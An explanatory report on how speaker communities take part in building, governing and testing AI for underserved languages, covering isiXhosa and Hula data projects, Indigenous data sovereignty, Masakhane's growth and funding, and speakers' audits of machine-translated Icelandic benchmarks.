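# Involving speaker communities in evaluating and governing AI for underserved languages

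## What is an underserved language, and what could its speakers decide about AI?

An underserved language is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) tools are missing or work much worse than in English, however many people speak it. Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages are underserved. Their speakers seldom decide what data developers collect, how developers test their systems or where companies use them. Since the late 2010s, researchers and community bodies have tried to change this. Masakhane, a network of researchers in African languages, builds datasets and tests with speakers, and Māori and African groups have written licences that set conditions on the use of their data. Researchers call such work participatory when the people affected help set the questions, do the work and share the credit.

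### Size and service

A language can have millions of speakers and still lack basic tools. isiXhosa, an official language of South Africa, has about 8 million native speakers and 11 million second-language speakers there. Schools, government and the media use it. Yet Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, counted only about 61 hours of publicly available isiXhosa speech data in early 2025. The shortage matters because speech recognition software, which turns speech into text, learns mainly from recordings that people have transcribed. By the end of 2025, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025), in *Swivuriso*, had presented a 3,000-hour speech collection in seven South African languages, with about 504 hours of isiXhosa from 485 speakers.

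Some much smaller languages have better digital support than their number of speakers would suggest. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000, but Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, rates digital support for Cherokee higher. The comparison comes from *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), which reviewed 150 research papers on "low-resource" languages, the field's usual term, and found little agreement on what the term means. Most papers defined it by the amount of data. Others considered politics and money, a lack of trained people and devices, or how much say speakers have over what gets built. A language can improve in one of these areas without improving in the others, and the 504 new hours of isiXhosa, for example, do not by themselves give isiXhosa speakers any control over who uses them.

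### Coverage in Africa

Marivate (2026) reports in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that of Africa's 2,144 languages, at least 150 (7%) have some speech recognition, 64 (3%) appear in a major benchmark, and 20 (under 1%) are supported by a regional large language model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that developers use to score and compare AI models. A large language model is the kind of system behind chatbots, which learns to produce text from very large amounts of it.

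Marivate counted the languages at each stage separately rather than tracking one shrinking group, so a language with a regional model need not be among the 64 in the benchmark. The figure of 150 is a minimum. It comes from *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition project that covers more than 1,600 languages worldwide, and the true African count may be much higher.

Including a language in a benchmark only makes it possible to measure how well a model does in it. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared English with 14 African languages on seven tasks, including reading comprehension and mathematics. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, averaged 81 points in English and 67 in the African languages. Gaps vary considerably between languages. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gave each Claude model's scores as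 a percentage of its own English score, and the best figures were about 80% for Yoruba, 91% for Swahili and 97% for Hindi. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so today's gaps may be smaller.

Part of the cause is probably the text that models learn from. In FineWeb2, a public collection of over 4 billion web documents in languages other than English, Russian accounts for 13% and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. Among the 14 languages, those with more text in FineWeb2 tended to score closer to English. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, though Azime and colleagues urge caution because there are so few data points. They also graded languages on their readiness for AI safety tests, based on text supply, translation quality, number of speakers and whether a national AI policy exists. None of these criteria concerns who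 makes the decisions. isiXhosa was graded "mostly ready", the second of four grades.

### What speakers could decide at each stage

Developers build a language system in steps, and each step involves a choice that speakers could make or share. The first choice in *COACT*, a roadmap for language AI projects by Petti, Claus and colleagues, is whether to build anything and, if so, what.

When data is then collected, as text or recordings, speakers can decide whose words go in, on what subjects and for what pay. For Swivuriso, teams of about three people per language each wrote at least 2,000 prompts directly in their own language, with instructions to adapt the topics to South African life. Speakers can also take material out, which can leave researchers with much less data. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* describes a speech project in Kanien'kéha, the language of the Mohawk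 people, for which researchers had 24 hours of recordings. Community members told them it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died. That left 3.46 hours, less than a fifth of an already tiny collection, all from one speaker.

A licence then sets out who may copy the data, for what purposes and on what conditions. A community can open its data to everyone, forbid certain uses or, as some community data licences do, charge certain users. Petti and colleagues advise agreeing on ownership in writing before development starts, in whatever language suits the people concerned. Timing matters because a community that publishes recordings under an open licence has little control over any system that a company later trains on them.

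During training, software adjusts a model until it captures patterns in the data. The choice of model depends on what people want as well as on technical factors. A translation app for market traders needs different data from a speech recogniser for elders who rarely write. In the *COACT* roadmap, developers explain the strengths and limits of the candidate models and choose one jointly with the community.

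Speakers could help decide what counts as a good answer when a model is tested. They could write the test items, choose the measure of success or name the errors that should block a release. Marivate argues that judging the fluency, accuracy, safety and cultural fit of machine-written text takes deep knowledge of a language and its culture, and that very few people with this knowledge are available for many languages. Developers can produce models much faster than these people can check them.

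When a system is ready to be deployed, speakers could decide where it will be used, for whom and after what trial, and whether anyone may withdraw it. Somebody must also pay for later repairs and updates, and Petti and colleagues would have the parties settle this before development begins.

### Degrees of involvement

Projects that call themselves "community-based" can involve anything from a single meeting to full local control. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) sorts them by who started the project, who shapes its goals and methods, who runs it day to day, and who owns and controls the data. The answers tend to go together, since outsiders who start a project usually control its design too. The paper uses these answers to define five levels and places earlier data-gathering projects on them.

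| Level | What the community does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives its views, for instance before launch; outsiders run the work | None listed |
| 2 | Supplies data or feedback; outsiders plan and control | Khinalug (Azerbaijan) |
| 3 | Runs the daily work on a design from outside | Meher and Woirata (Indonesia) |
| 4 | Substantially reshapes the goals and methods of a project that outsiders began | Tsuut'ina (Canada) |
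| 5 | Starts, designs and runs the project and governs the data | Hula (Papua New Guinea) |

The four questions do not cover pay. A speaker who is paid to record an hour of speech but has no part in the plan takes part at level 2, whatever the fee. A project can provide either fair pay or control without the other. According to Petti and colleagues, most participatory AI projects still inform or consult people without making them partners or handing over control.

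The level 5 example, Vavanagi, is a platform for Hula, a language with about 10,000 speakers. It began in a WhatsApp group whose members were discussing Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. One member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, built the platform using AI coding tools. An administrator loads English sentences, and volunteers from the group type in Hula translations and can add voice recordings. Four reviewers, who also run the WhatsApp group, check the translations for clarity, consistency and cultural fit, and send doubtful ones back with comments. Hula people in the cities, who often use the language less but have more money, pay into a prize pool. Translators, who are mostly in the village, earn 0.10 kina a sentence from it.

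By early 2026, 77 translators had produced 12,124 sentence pairs. The first 2,000 took two weeks, and the next 1,500 took three days. Reviewers approved 91% of the sentences at the first attempt, and the technology had cost less than 20 US dollars in total. At the current rate, prizes for the whole collection would total about 1,200 kina, so the project depends far more on goodwill than on pay.

These results cover only data collection. The community has not yet trained a translation or speech model, so nobody knows how well one would work. The sentences are short, with a median of eight words. Olewale and colleagues, one from the Hula community and two from the University of Melbourne, gave their own project its level 5 rating. The data are stored in Firebase, a commercial cloud database, so the community governs its records on rented infrastructure. Even so, the project shows that a community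 of this size can start and run the early stages itself at very little cost.

### Data sovereignty and open data

Control of data is a large part of level 5. This control is usually called data sovereignty, and the handout *The CARE Principles* (2025) gives two meanings of the term. In mainstream use, it means that digital information falls under the laws of the country where it is stored. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of a people to govern the collection, ownership and use of its own data. If a Hula recording were stored on a server in Virginia, it would fall under US law in the mainstream sense, but the Hula people would keep their authority over it in the Indigenous sense. Speaker communities use the term in the Indigenous sense.

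The CARE principles are the best-known guide to putting Indigenous data sovereignty into practice. They came out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana and were first formally published in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Collective benefit means that the people as a whole should gain from the data, for instance through better policy and services. Authority to control means that they should have access to data about themselves and the power to set rules for its use, even when a museum or government already holds it. Responsibility means that those who work with the data owe the people a respectful relationship and help in building local skills. Ethics means that the people themselves should judge what counts as a benefit, a harm or an acceptable future use.

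Carroll and colleagues meant CARE to complement FAIR, a set of principles from 2016 under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR describes the properties of a dataset, so an archive of recordings with good labels, a standard format and a download button can satisfy it even if no speaker ever agreed to the downloads. CARE deals with people and purposes. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) asks institutions to lead with CARE, to treat it as a minimum and to give precedence to a people's own rules where these exist. CARE is guidance and carries no penalties. It addresses Indigenous peoples in particular, so applying it to a national language such as Hindi requires further argument. The alliance notes some interest in extending it this way.

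The practical case for open data is that restricted datasets are hard to obtain, especially for researchers in poorer countries. Marivate and colleagues released Swivuriso under an open licence that requires users only to credit the source. Rajab and colleagues reply that open licensing treats users as if they had roughly equal means. When anyone may use a dataset, the firms with the most money and computing power gain the most, and few of them are African. The two sides of this disagreement overlap, since Vukosi Marivate and two other researchers co-wrote both papers. The papers appeared within a year of each other, and their isiXhosa recordings are licensed on different terms.

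### Languages as raw material

Steven Bird, a language technologist at Charles Darwin University in Australia, objects to the field treating Indigenous languages as "data ready for the taking" (*Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, 2020), and better licences would not settle his objection. One example is the "zero resource scenario", in which researchers try to process a language from recordings alone, as though nobody knew anything about it. He cites a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings and translations but did not want the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or list of sounds, and felt no need to talk to speakers. Bird argues that this pushes aside the people who hold authority over local knowledge, and so repeats one of the causes of language loss.

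Bird also doubts the usual justification for such work, that it helps save languages. He wrote that after 25 years there was scant evidence that documentation had done much to save them, and that technologists did not systematically check whether their tools helped. He includes his own earlier projects in this criticism. He also quotes Callum Clayton-Dixon, an Anaiwan man who said "you don't revive a language with an app" at a government-backed meeting on digital language projects.

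The paper draws on earlier scholarship and on Bird's years in an Aboriginal community in Arnhem Land, but it does not measure how common the bad practice is. Its argument also fits small oral languages better than isiXhosa, which has an established written form and millions of speakers who could use ordinary voice and translation tools. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, Bird (2022) rejects a single scale from under-resourced to high-resource and distinguishes standardised, local and contact languages.

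He advises technologists to build relationships first and to start from what people already want to do, much as the Hula translators did for themselves. He also warns that no community has a single view, and that an outsider can serve one clan or gatekeeper without realising it.

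## How does Masakhane organise research by speakers of African languages?

Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, is an African research network. Many of its members speak the languages they work on. It set out to cover a whole continent, unlike the Hula volunteers, who work on one language. According to Stellenbosch University, the machine learning engineer Jade Abbott established the network in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school that met in Kenya that year.

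Africa was short of researchers as well as data. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the field's five major conferences were African. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) cite this count in Masakhane's founding paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, and add that researchers on the continent were scattered and out of touch with one another. The paper's first listed author is ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", which represents the whole Masakhane community.

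### Roles and recruitment

In their case study of machine translation, Nekoto and colleagues identified the people it depends on. Content creators write or record material in one language, and translators translate it into another. Curators choose texts for a dataset and check their quality. Language technologists train the models, and evaluators measure how well the models work. Stakeholders, the paper's term for the people a system will affect, create the demand for this work.

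For English and French, these groups have long supported one another. Translations help technologists build better systems, which lead to more translation. In many African languages, this cycle breaks down at several points. Writers may have no keyboard with the right letters. Curators from elsewhere may not notice that a sentence and its supposed translation do not match, and evaluators who cannot read the language rely on automatic scores. Nekoto and colleagues proposed filling every role with people who speak the language or come from a country where it is spoken. Where that was impossible, members would at least teach one another.

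Masakhane set no entry requirements and assigned no fixed roles. Organisers found members through the Indaba, universities, local meetups, Twitter and press coverage. Someone who joined because they wanted school materials in their own language might follow a tutorial, find a mentor and end up training a translation model. The tutorials ran on Google's computers through Google Colab, which members opened in a web browser, so they did not need powerful machines. The community met in weekly video calls and on Slack, a messaging service. Members voted on the agendas, and they published the notes so that people who missed a few weeks could catch up. Researchers from outside Africa could also join, and the more experienced ones often became mentors.

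Within about a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had taken part in Masakhane. In February 2020, 37 of them answered a voluntary survey. Most were undergraduates, though not necessarily in computer science, and 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. People who had stopped taking part were probably less likely to answer.

Members also started their own datasets. A Nigerian team translated its own writings, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. In South Africa, a translator at the national parliament helped a technologist access public translations that were hard to reach through the parliament's internal tools.

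### Translation models in 2020

By the time the paper appeared, 33 members had contributed 46 benchmarks, each consisting of a translation model, a test set and a score. The benchmarks covered translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and from three languages into English. Members picked the languages they cared about most. Sixteen of the languages were in the "left behind" group in a widely used classification, which means they had almost no digital data.

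Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of texts that religious publishers had translated for missionary purposes. The test sentences usually came from the same collection, so a good score showed that a model could translate other religious text. To test the models on other subjects, 11 volunteers checked 707 translations of text from a COVID-19 survey and a selection of TED talks. They covered nine languages within ten days, often with help from family or friends.

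The volunteers corrected each machine translation rather than giving it a mark, and software then compared the original output with the corrected version. The table shows results for six languages as BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and phrases two translations share.

| Language | Training examples | Religious texts, automatic test | COVID-19 survey, against speakers' corrections | TED talks, against speakers' corrections |
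|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The Luo and Igbo models looked equally good on the automatic test, but on the TED talks the Igbo model scored 33.7 and the Luo model 7.9. The Luo evaluator made more corrections than there were words in the corrected text. If anything, the scores in the last two columns should overstate the models' quality, because each corrected version started from the model's own sentence.

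The checks were small and sometimes rested on one person's judgement. The Yoruba figure of 85.9 comes from 39 sentences. Two people corrected the same Hausa translations, and the correlation between their results was only 0.56. Igbo has many dialects, and the model mixed them while the evaluator had to settle on one, which may explain part of Igbo's low score on the COVID-19 survey. Far larger models have since replaced those of 2020, so these figures don't describe what software can do now. Still, people who could read the output found failures that the standard test had missed.

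Nekoto and colleagues described the project as an experiment and judged it by the number and variety of participants, languages and results. The project shows that volunteers without formal training can build and check translation models in dozens of languages. Because the researchers had no comparison group, they could not tell whether a paid team would have done so faster or better.

### MasakhaNER, from recruitment to authorship

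The network's next large project was on named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Search tools, spell-checkers and voice assistants use it. In *MasakhaNER*, Adelani, Abbott and colleagues (2021) built a dataset for ten widely spoken languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. They chose languages with online news and available volunteers, so a language without a news site could not have been included. For half of the ten, speakers labelled news published by foreign broadcasters (the BBC, Voice of America or Deutsche Welle).

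For each language, two to six native speakers from the regions that the news covered volunteered through Masakhane. After training with an existing guide, they marked every person, place, organisation and date in about 26,700 sentences. The organisers then held a workshop for each language, where annotators discussed their disagreements and corrected mistakes.

The team measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the share of cases on which annotators agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For whole names, the scores ranged from 0.96 to 1. Kinyarwanda, Luo, Swahili and Wolof all scored exactly 1, but in these languages two people labelled each word and had instructions to settle any conflict between themselves. These scores show that the annotators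 ended in agreement, but give little evidence of how often they would have agreed working alone.

None of the annotators were paid, and all of them are among the paper's 61 authors. Authorship is much more valuable to a student or researcher than it would be to a farmer or trader who speaks Luo, and this probably affects who volunteers.

The labels made a large difference. The team trained the same type of model on different data and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Trained on more than 14,000 English sentences, the model averaged 37 across six of the African languages. Trained on about 1,900 Hausa sentences, it averaged 53 across the same six, and trained on each language's own data, it averaged 77. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022), which many of the same people co-wrote,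 introduced a successor dataset.

### How much growth can Masakhane take credit for?

Research on African languages has grown quickly. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 papers by 78 authors in 2006 and 287 papers by 1,103 authors in 2024, with the sharpest rise after 2019. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower set of venues and reports about 47 papers in 2019, 101 in 2020 and 207 in 2023.

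The timing of this growth is consistent with Masakhane having contributed, but also with other explanations. Alabi and colleagues hypothesise that the growth came from new multilingual models and datasets, community initiatives such as Masakhane and its Ethiopian counterpart EthioNLP, and funding from programmes such as the Lacuna Fund. Belay and colleagues also credit grassroots groups, along with the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Language research grew worldwide in these years, so the African total would probably have risen somewhat even without Masakhane.

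Few papers name Masakhane directly. Belay and colleagues could identify affiliations for 1,367 papers, and Masakhane appears on 31 of them, or about 2%. The University of Pretoria appears on the most, with 53, followed by Carnegie Mellon University in the United States with 44 and Saarland University in Germany with 38. Only five papers acknowledge support from Masakhane, compared with 52 for the US National Science Foundation and 47 for Google. These counts miss members who list only their university, and they don't show whether co-authors met on Slack.

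Particular datasets are easier to credit. Alabi and colleagues attribute the popularity of named entity research in African languages partly to MasakhaNER. The language-access non-profit CLEAR Global credits recent progress to Mozilla's Common Voice, the Lacuna Fund, the African Next Voices project and Masakhane's new Hub, among others. Masakhane members also helped to write both surveys. Tajuddeen Gwadabe of Masakhane co-wrote one, and two people who worked on MasakhaNER co-wrote the other. The surveys' counts may be sound, but their explanations come partly from insiders. Masakhane produced datasets that others use and brought hundreds of people into the field, but nobody has measured how much of the overall growth it caused.

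The growth has also been uneven. Over 70% of the African languages and dialects that Alabi and colleagues found in the literature appeared in fewer than five papers. Belay and colleagues counted 204 papers mentioning Amharic, which has 57 million speakers, and 25 mentioning Nigerian Pidgin, which has 121 million. They think that how much research a language gets depends more on institutions, available data and language policy than on its number of speakers.

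### From volunteers to a funded Hub

Masakhane is a volunteer network, but it has also used outside funding. A grant from Google Cloud paid for training the larger translation models of 2020. The Lacuna Fund, set up by the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), then made grants for African language data. Tech Gist Africa lists two Masakhane projects among the fund's awards, one led by Abbott to translate scientific writing and another for entity recognition datasets.

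Masakhane now has a legal body, the Masakhane Research Foundation, which anchors a larger programme called the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Kathleen Siminyu, a co-author of the founding paper, chairs the foundation's board. According to her profile at the DAIR Institute, where she is a researcher, building open datasets led her to look for licences that return more benefit to communities. *2026, the year we shine* (siobhan, 2025), a post on the Deep Learning Indaba's site, describes Vukosi Marivate as a co-founder of the foundation and now its adviser. Marivate also co-founded Lelapa AI, an African start-up. The foundation therefore shares some people with the universities and the young African AI industry.

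Chenai Chair, who previously worked on African languages at the Mozilla Foundation, leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The Hub's page also lists Gwadabe, who oversees its main projects and has managed more than $1 million in research funding. Grants and finance have separate heads, and the finance head's duties include "compliance with donor requirements". The page does not describe any way for members of the network, or speakers of any language, to elect the leadership.

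The Hub's stated goal is to "empower one billion Africans by 2029", which would be hard to test, but its data targets are more precise. *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* (Chair, 2026), written by the Hub's director, sets out plans to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages and to build benchmarks for up to 100. Chair expects 500 hours to be enough to adapt a speech recogniser to an error rate of roughly one word in ten. The Hub's funding partners are the Gates Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, IDRC and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

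Volunteers can still take part. Masakhane's *We're looking for testers* invites annotators and students to try a new labelling tool, and the community has asked researchers, students and language experts to write chapters for an open guide to building language systems. In 2026, the Hub paid for a session on both at the Indaba in Lagos. Abdulmumin, one of the session's organisers, writes that the audience asked for support for sign languages and that the team has since added a way to record gestures on video. All six organisers were researchers at universities in Africa, Europe and the Americas.

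### How LINGUA Africa chose its projects

The Hub also gives grants, and demand for them has risen steeply. A 2025 pilot drew nearly 100 applications from 22 countries, according to TechTrendsKE's *Masakhane Hub Issues Call for Proposals to Integrate 50 African Languages*. A larger call closed in January 2026. ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa's digital language gap* reports that it sought speech data in 18 languages, with attention to gender balance, and datasets for 50 languages overall. Non-profits, social enterprises and research organisations with a base or presence in Africa could apply, and had to explain how they would build and share their data.

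The third round, LINGUA Africa, closed on 15 June 2026. The call, in AI4D's *LINGUA Africa*, invited researchers, start-ups and community organisations to propose datasets, tools and applications. The Masakhane African Languages Hub received more than 800 applications and chose 26, about 3%. Brittle Paper, a magazine of African literature, reports that 85% of the applications came from Africa and that grants were worth up to $250,000. Some winners receive money and computing power, while others receive only computing power.

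The projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Arusha Technical College is building an open dataset for Tanzanian Sign Language, and the Women Lawyers Association of Malawi is working on legal help in Chichewa for women and girls. HausaNLP, a Nigerian research community, is adapting speech technology to four Hausa dialects. Many other projects concern health or farming.

Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists a host organisation and country for each project. Twenty-one of the 26 hosts are in Africa, counting the World Health Organization, which is listed under Kenya. The other five are in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates. Crails, a US company, is building a collection of medical speech in Luganda, and KmerAI, in France, is recording three Cameroonian languages. The list shows which organisation receives each grant and is accountable for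 it, but a host's location is a poor guide to who does the work, since a group abroad may consist of speakers and a local institute may employ none.

The Hub says it leads LINGUA Africa in collaboration with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. Microsoft says all four launched it, and thanks the other three for their support "throughout the evaluation and selection process". The funders therefore had some part in choosing the winners. Neither announcement names the judges, explains how they weighed the applications or identifies who made the final decision.

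### Is this community control?

How far Masakhane involves a speaker community depends on whether that community is the network's members or everyone who speaks a language. In 2020, the members chose their languages, voted on agendas, built the models and published under their own names, which comes close to level 5 on the scale that Olewale and colleagues used for the Hula project. The case for that rating is weaker for Igbo speakers at large, who did not choose the project or appoint the volunteers, who were often students or researchers. A linguist from Kano may know Hausa perfectly and still have different interests from a Hausa-speaking herder, for instance in whether to publish a dataset quickly or keep it private.

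The growth of the Hub also gives speakers less freedom to choose their work, because grant applicants have to fit the call, while volunteers could work on any language they liked. Funders help decide that health and agriculture take priority over subjects such as poetry or religious texts, and that datasets should be open. Many speakers may want this, but a community that disagrees can only decline to apply, and most languages have no other foreseeable source of funding on this scale.

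Chair, the Hub's director, concedes much of this. In *Linguistic Diversity* (Chair, 2026), an interview before that year's AI summit in India, Chair advises people to "follow the money" when companies take an interest in African languages, and asks whether those who supply the data also build the technology. Chair defends the Hub by arguing that no single body can handle all of Africa's changing languages, so the work needs governments, linguists, sociologists, African companies and speakers together. African companies matter because they could turn the data into tools at home, so that people do more than collect data for others. Chair also notes that Masakhane's members started when others dismissed the idea, and that small groups which have digitised their own languages now take part in governing them. Such groups can still miss international meetings because they cannot get visas in time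 or afford the flights.

The Hub's staff often discuss who owns a language and who can consent on its behalf. Chair, when asked about permission, says "I don't have the answer". Chair would involve state-recognised language councils and have teams speak to a chief or village head before collecting data, but warns that patriarchal customs can keep women out of the process. If people do not want their language digitised, the project should not go ahead.

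The Hub went further in its 2026 governance proposals, which appear in Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*. It wants partnerships to move beyond the usual relationship between funder and recipient, and the value of data and research to go mainly to Africans. It says contributors should receive an explanation they can easily understand, fair compensation, access to the resulting technology and "a clear say" in how others use it. Developers should use data only for purposes contributors have agreed to. The Hub also calls for computing infrastructure under African control.

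These are proposals, and the Hub's own programmes do not yet meet all of them. LINGUA Africa depends on American foundations and companies for funding. Its emphasis on open data can also conflict with the rule about purposes. For example, a mother in Uganda might agree to record her questions about childbirth in Acholi for a health project. If the project publishes the recordings under a fully open licence, a company could use them to train a call-centre system, or a government could use them to improve its phone surveillance, without asking her.

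## Do speakers find faults in tests that developers miss?

Masakhane's volunteers corrected the output of models in 2020, and speakers can also check the tests used to evaluate models. Developers often build a test for an underserved language by running an English one through translation software. They may release this machine-translated benchmark without asking anyone who speaks the language to read it. A translated question can lose its meaning or give away its answer, and no one can tell from the score alone whether the model or the question was at fault.

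### Twelve tests in Icelandic

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked 12 benchmarks that developers use for Icelandic. They sampled a random tenth of each benchmark, or 250 items from the largest ones, for a total of 1,736 items. Three of the researchers, all with backgrounds in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated the items as valid, flawed if they had errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary, or severely flawed if, for example, the answer was wrong or the text was plainly a poor machine translation.

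The table gives the raters' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which runs from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1), like the kappa scores for MasakhaNER.

| Test | Origin | Items rated | Alpha | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | 0.22 | No valid items |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | 0.31 | Under 10% valid |
| ARC, EuroEval version | Machine translation | 112 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
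| ARC, Miðeind version | Machine translation, localised | 112 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | Written by a language model | 250 | 0.71 | Under half valid |
| IcelandicQA | Written by a language model, corrected by people | 200 | 0.54 | Much better than MultiWikiQA |
| Belebele | Described as human translation | 90 | 0.49 | Surprisingly few valid items |
| WinoGrande | Human translation, localised | 109 | 0.54 | No severe flaws |
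| NQiI | Questions from people | 213 | 0.73 | Some answers do not fit the question |
| ScaLA | Icelandic text altered by software | 102 | 0.52 | Some "wrong" sentences are correct |
| IceEC | Proofread Icelandic text | 250 | 0.63 | Counts changes of style as grammar errors |
| GED | Proofread Icelandic text | 20 | 0.74 | No particular fault described |

The raters agreed least about HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage. No rater accepted any of the items, so they disagreed only about how bad the items were. The MMLU result is much less certain because it is based on 28 exam questions.

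ARC consists of science questions from American schools. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, and EuroEval, a European testing project, each use their own Icelandic version. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both versions, and Ingimundarson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had assessed the quality of either. The difference between 20% and 55% is therefore poor evidence for the value of speakers' checks. Miðeind may have given the model better instructions. It seems to have asked for Icelandic names, which helped many questions read naturally but turned the chemist Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson". One question in the EuroEval version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

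Two other comparisons are more informative about human involvement. People translated WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and adapted it to Iceland, and the raters found no severe flaws in the sample they checked. A language model wrote the questions and answers in both IcelandicQA and MultiWikiQA, but people corrected only IcelandicQA, which was rated much better.

Belebele, a reading test, shows that a test labeled "human-translated" can still contain translation errors. Its makers said that experts had translated it without translation software, but one Icelandic item includes *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird, among options that are otherwise all countries or similar places. The correct answer was Turkey the country, which is *Tyrkland* in Icelandic. The researchers who reported the error suspect that at least some of the translators used software.

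ScaLA tests whether a model can tell real sentences from ones that software has damaged by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. None of its makers spoke Icelandic, and they checked a sample only in Danish. Some of the Icelandic sentences are still grammatical after losing a word. The test also counts as correct some sentences from parliamentary transcripts that have the note "Speaker rings" in the middle, where the chair rang a bell.

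The study has several weaknesses. Its authors rated the tests themselves and often knew which were machine-made, which may have made them stricter. They considered agreement between raters questionable for three tests. They left out two tests that some of them had helped to create, and did not measure how the flaws affect models' scores. EuroEval still offers the worst tests, including HellaSwag, in its software but appears to keep their results off its public rankings, which suggests that someone was already wary of them.

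Icelandic is also better served than most languages, with a state-funded language technology programme and a regular place in an international translation contest. In the 2024 contest, human translators scored 93 out of 100 for Icelandic and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82. Machine-translated tests are probably worse in languages that software translates less well, but the Icelandic figures do not measure how much worse.

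### How flawed items change a score

Suppose that a test has four options per question and that models can only guess at flawed questions. If *v* is the share of valid items and *a* is a model's accuracy on them, its expected score is:

score = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × 25%

Suppose one model answers 90% of valid items correctly, another answers 60%, and both guess a quarter of the invalid items correctly. If a fifth of the items are valid, the models score 38% (18 + 20) and 32% (12 + 20), so a real difference of 30 points shrinks to 6. If 55% of the items are valid, they score about 61% and 44%, a gap of 16.5 points. Guessing adds the same amount to both scores, so the gap shrinks in proportion to the share of valid items. Even a perfect model would score only 40% on the test with a fifth of its items valid, and a reader might conclude that no model understood the language.

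A small gap between two models is also harder to tell from luck, especially on a short test. On a test of about 1,100 items, a 6-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the better model would almost certainly score higher. With 277 items, the size of the Icelandic MMLU set, the margin is about 8 points, and the test could not reliably separate the two models.

The assumption that models can only guess on flawed items is probably too pessimistic, since many of the Icelandic flaws were minor and a model may answer a question correctly despite a spelling mistake. In the EuroEval version of ARC, 37% of items were severely flawed. If models had to guess only on those items, the two scores would be about 66% and 47%, leaving a gap of 19 points.

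Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a harmless error in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. One German problem had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday". Strictly speaking, this made the problem unsolvable, but most models inferred the intended meaning and answered correctly.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' answers to questions translated into European Union languages, with and without translation errors. They controlled for whether each model could solve the English original. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error, a far smaller drop than guessing would cause. By one count, 63% of the answers to translated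 questions involved such an error, which lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points. Removing the estimated effect barely changed the models' ranking.

These results may not hold for underserved languages, where translations are often worse. AI models labelled the errors, and even the best of them matched professional translators only moderately well in locating errors, with an F1 score of 0.55 out of 1.

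A flaw can also push a score below chance. If the answer key is wrong, a strong model loses the point for answering correctly, while a weak model sometimes gains it by guessing. Other flaws make questions too easy. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence in which a girl ate fewer beans than meat because one of them "made her full". The Estonian verb in the machine translation is singular, so only "meat" fits, and a model can answer from grammar rather than common sense. The human translators rephrased the sentence to remove the clue. Among the items that could be compared, up to 15.2% had lost their original meaning in machine translation.

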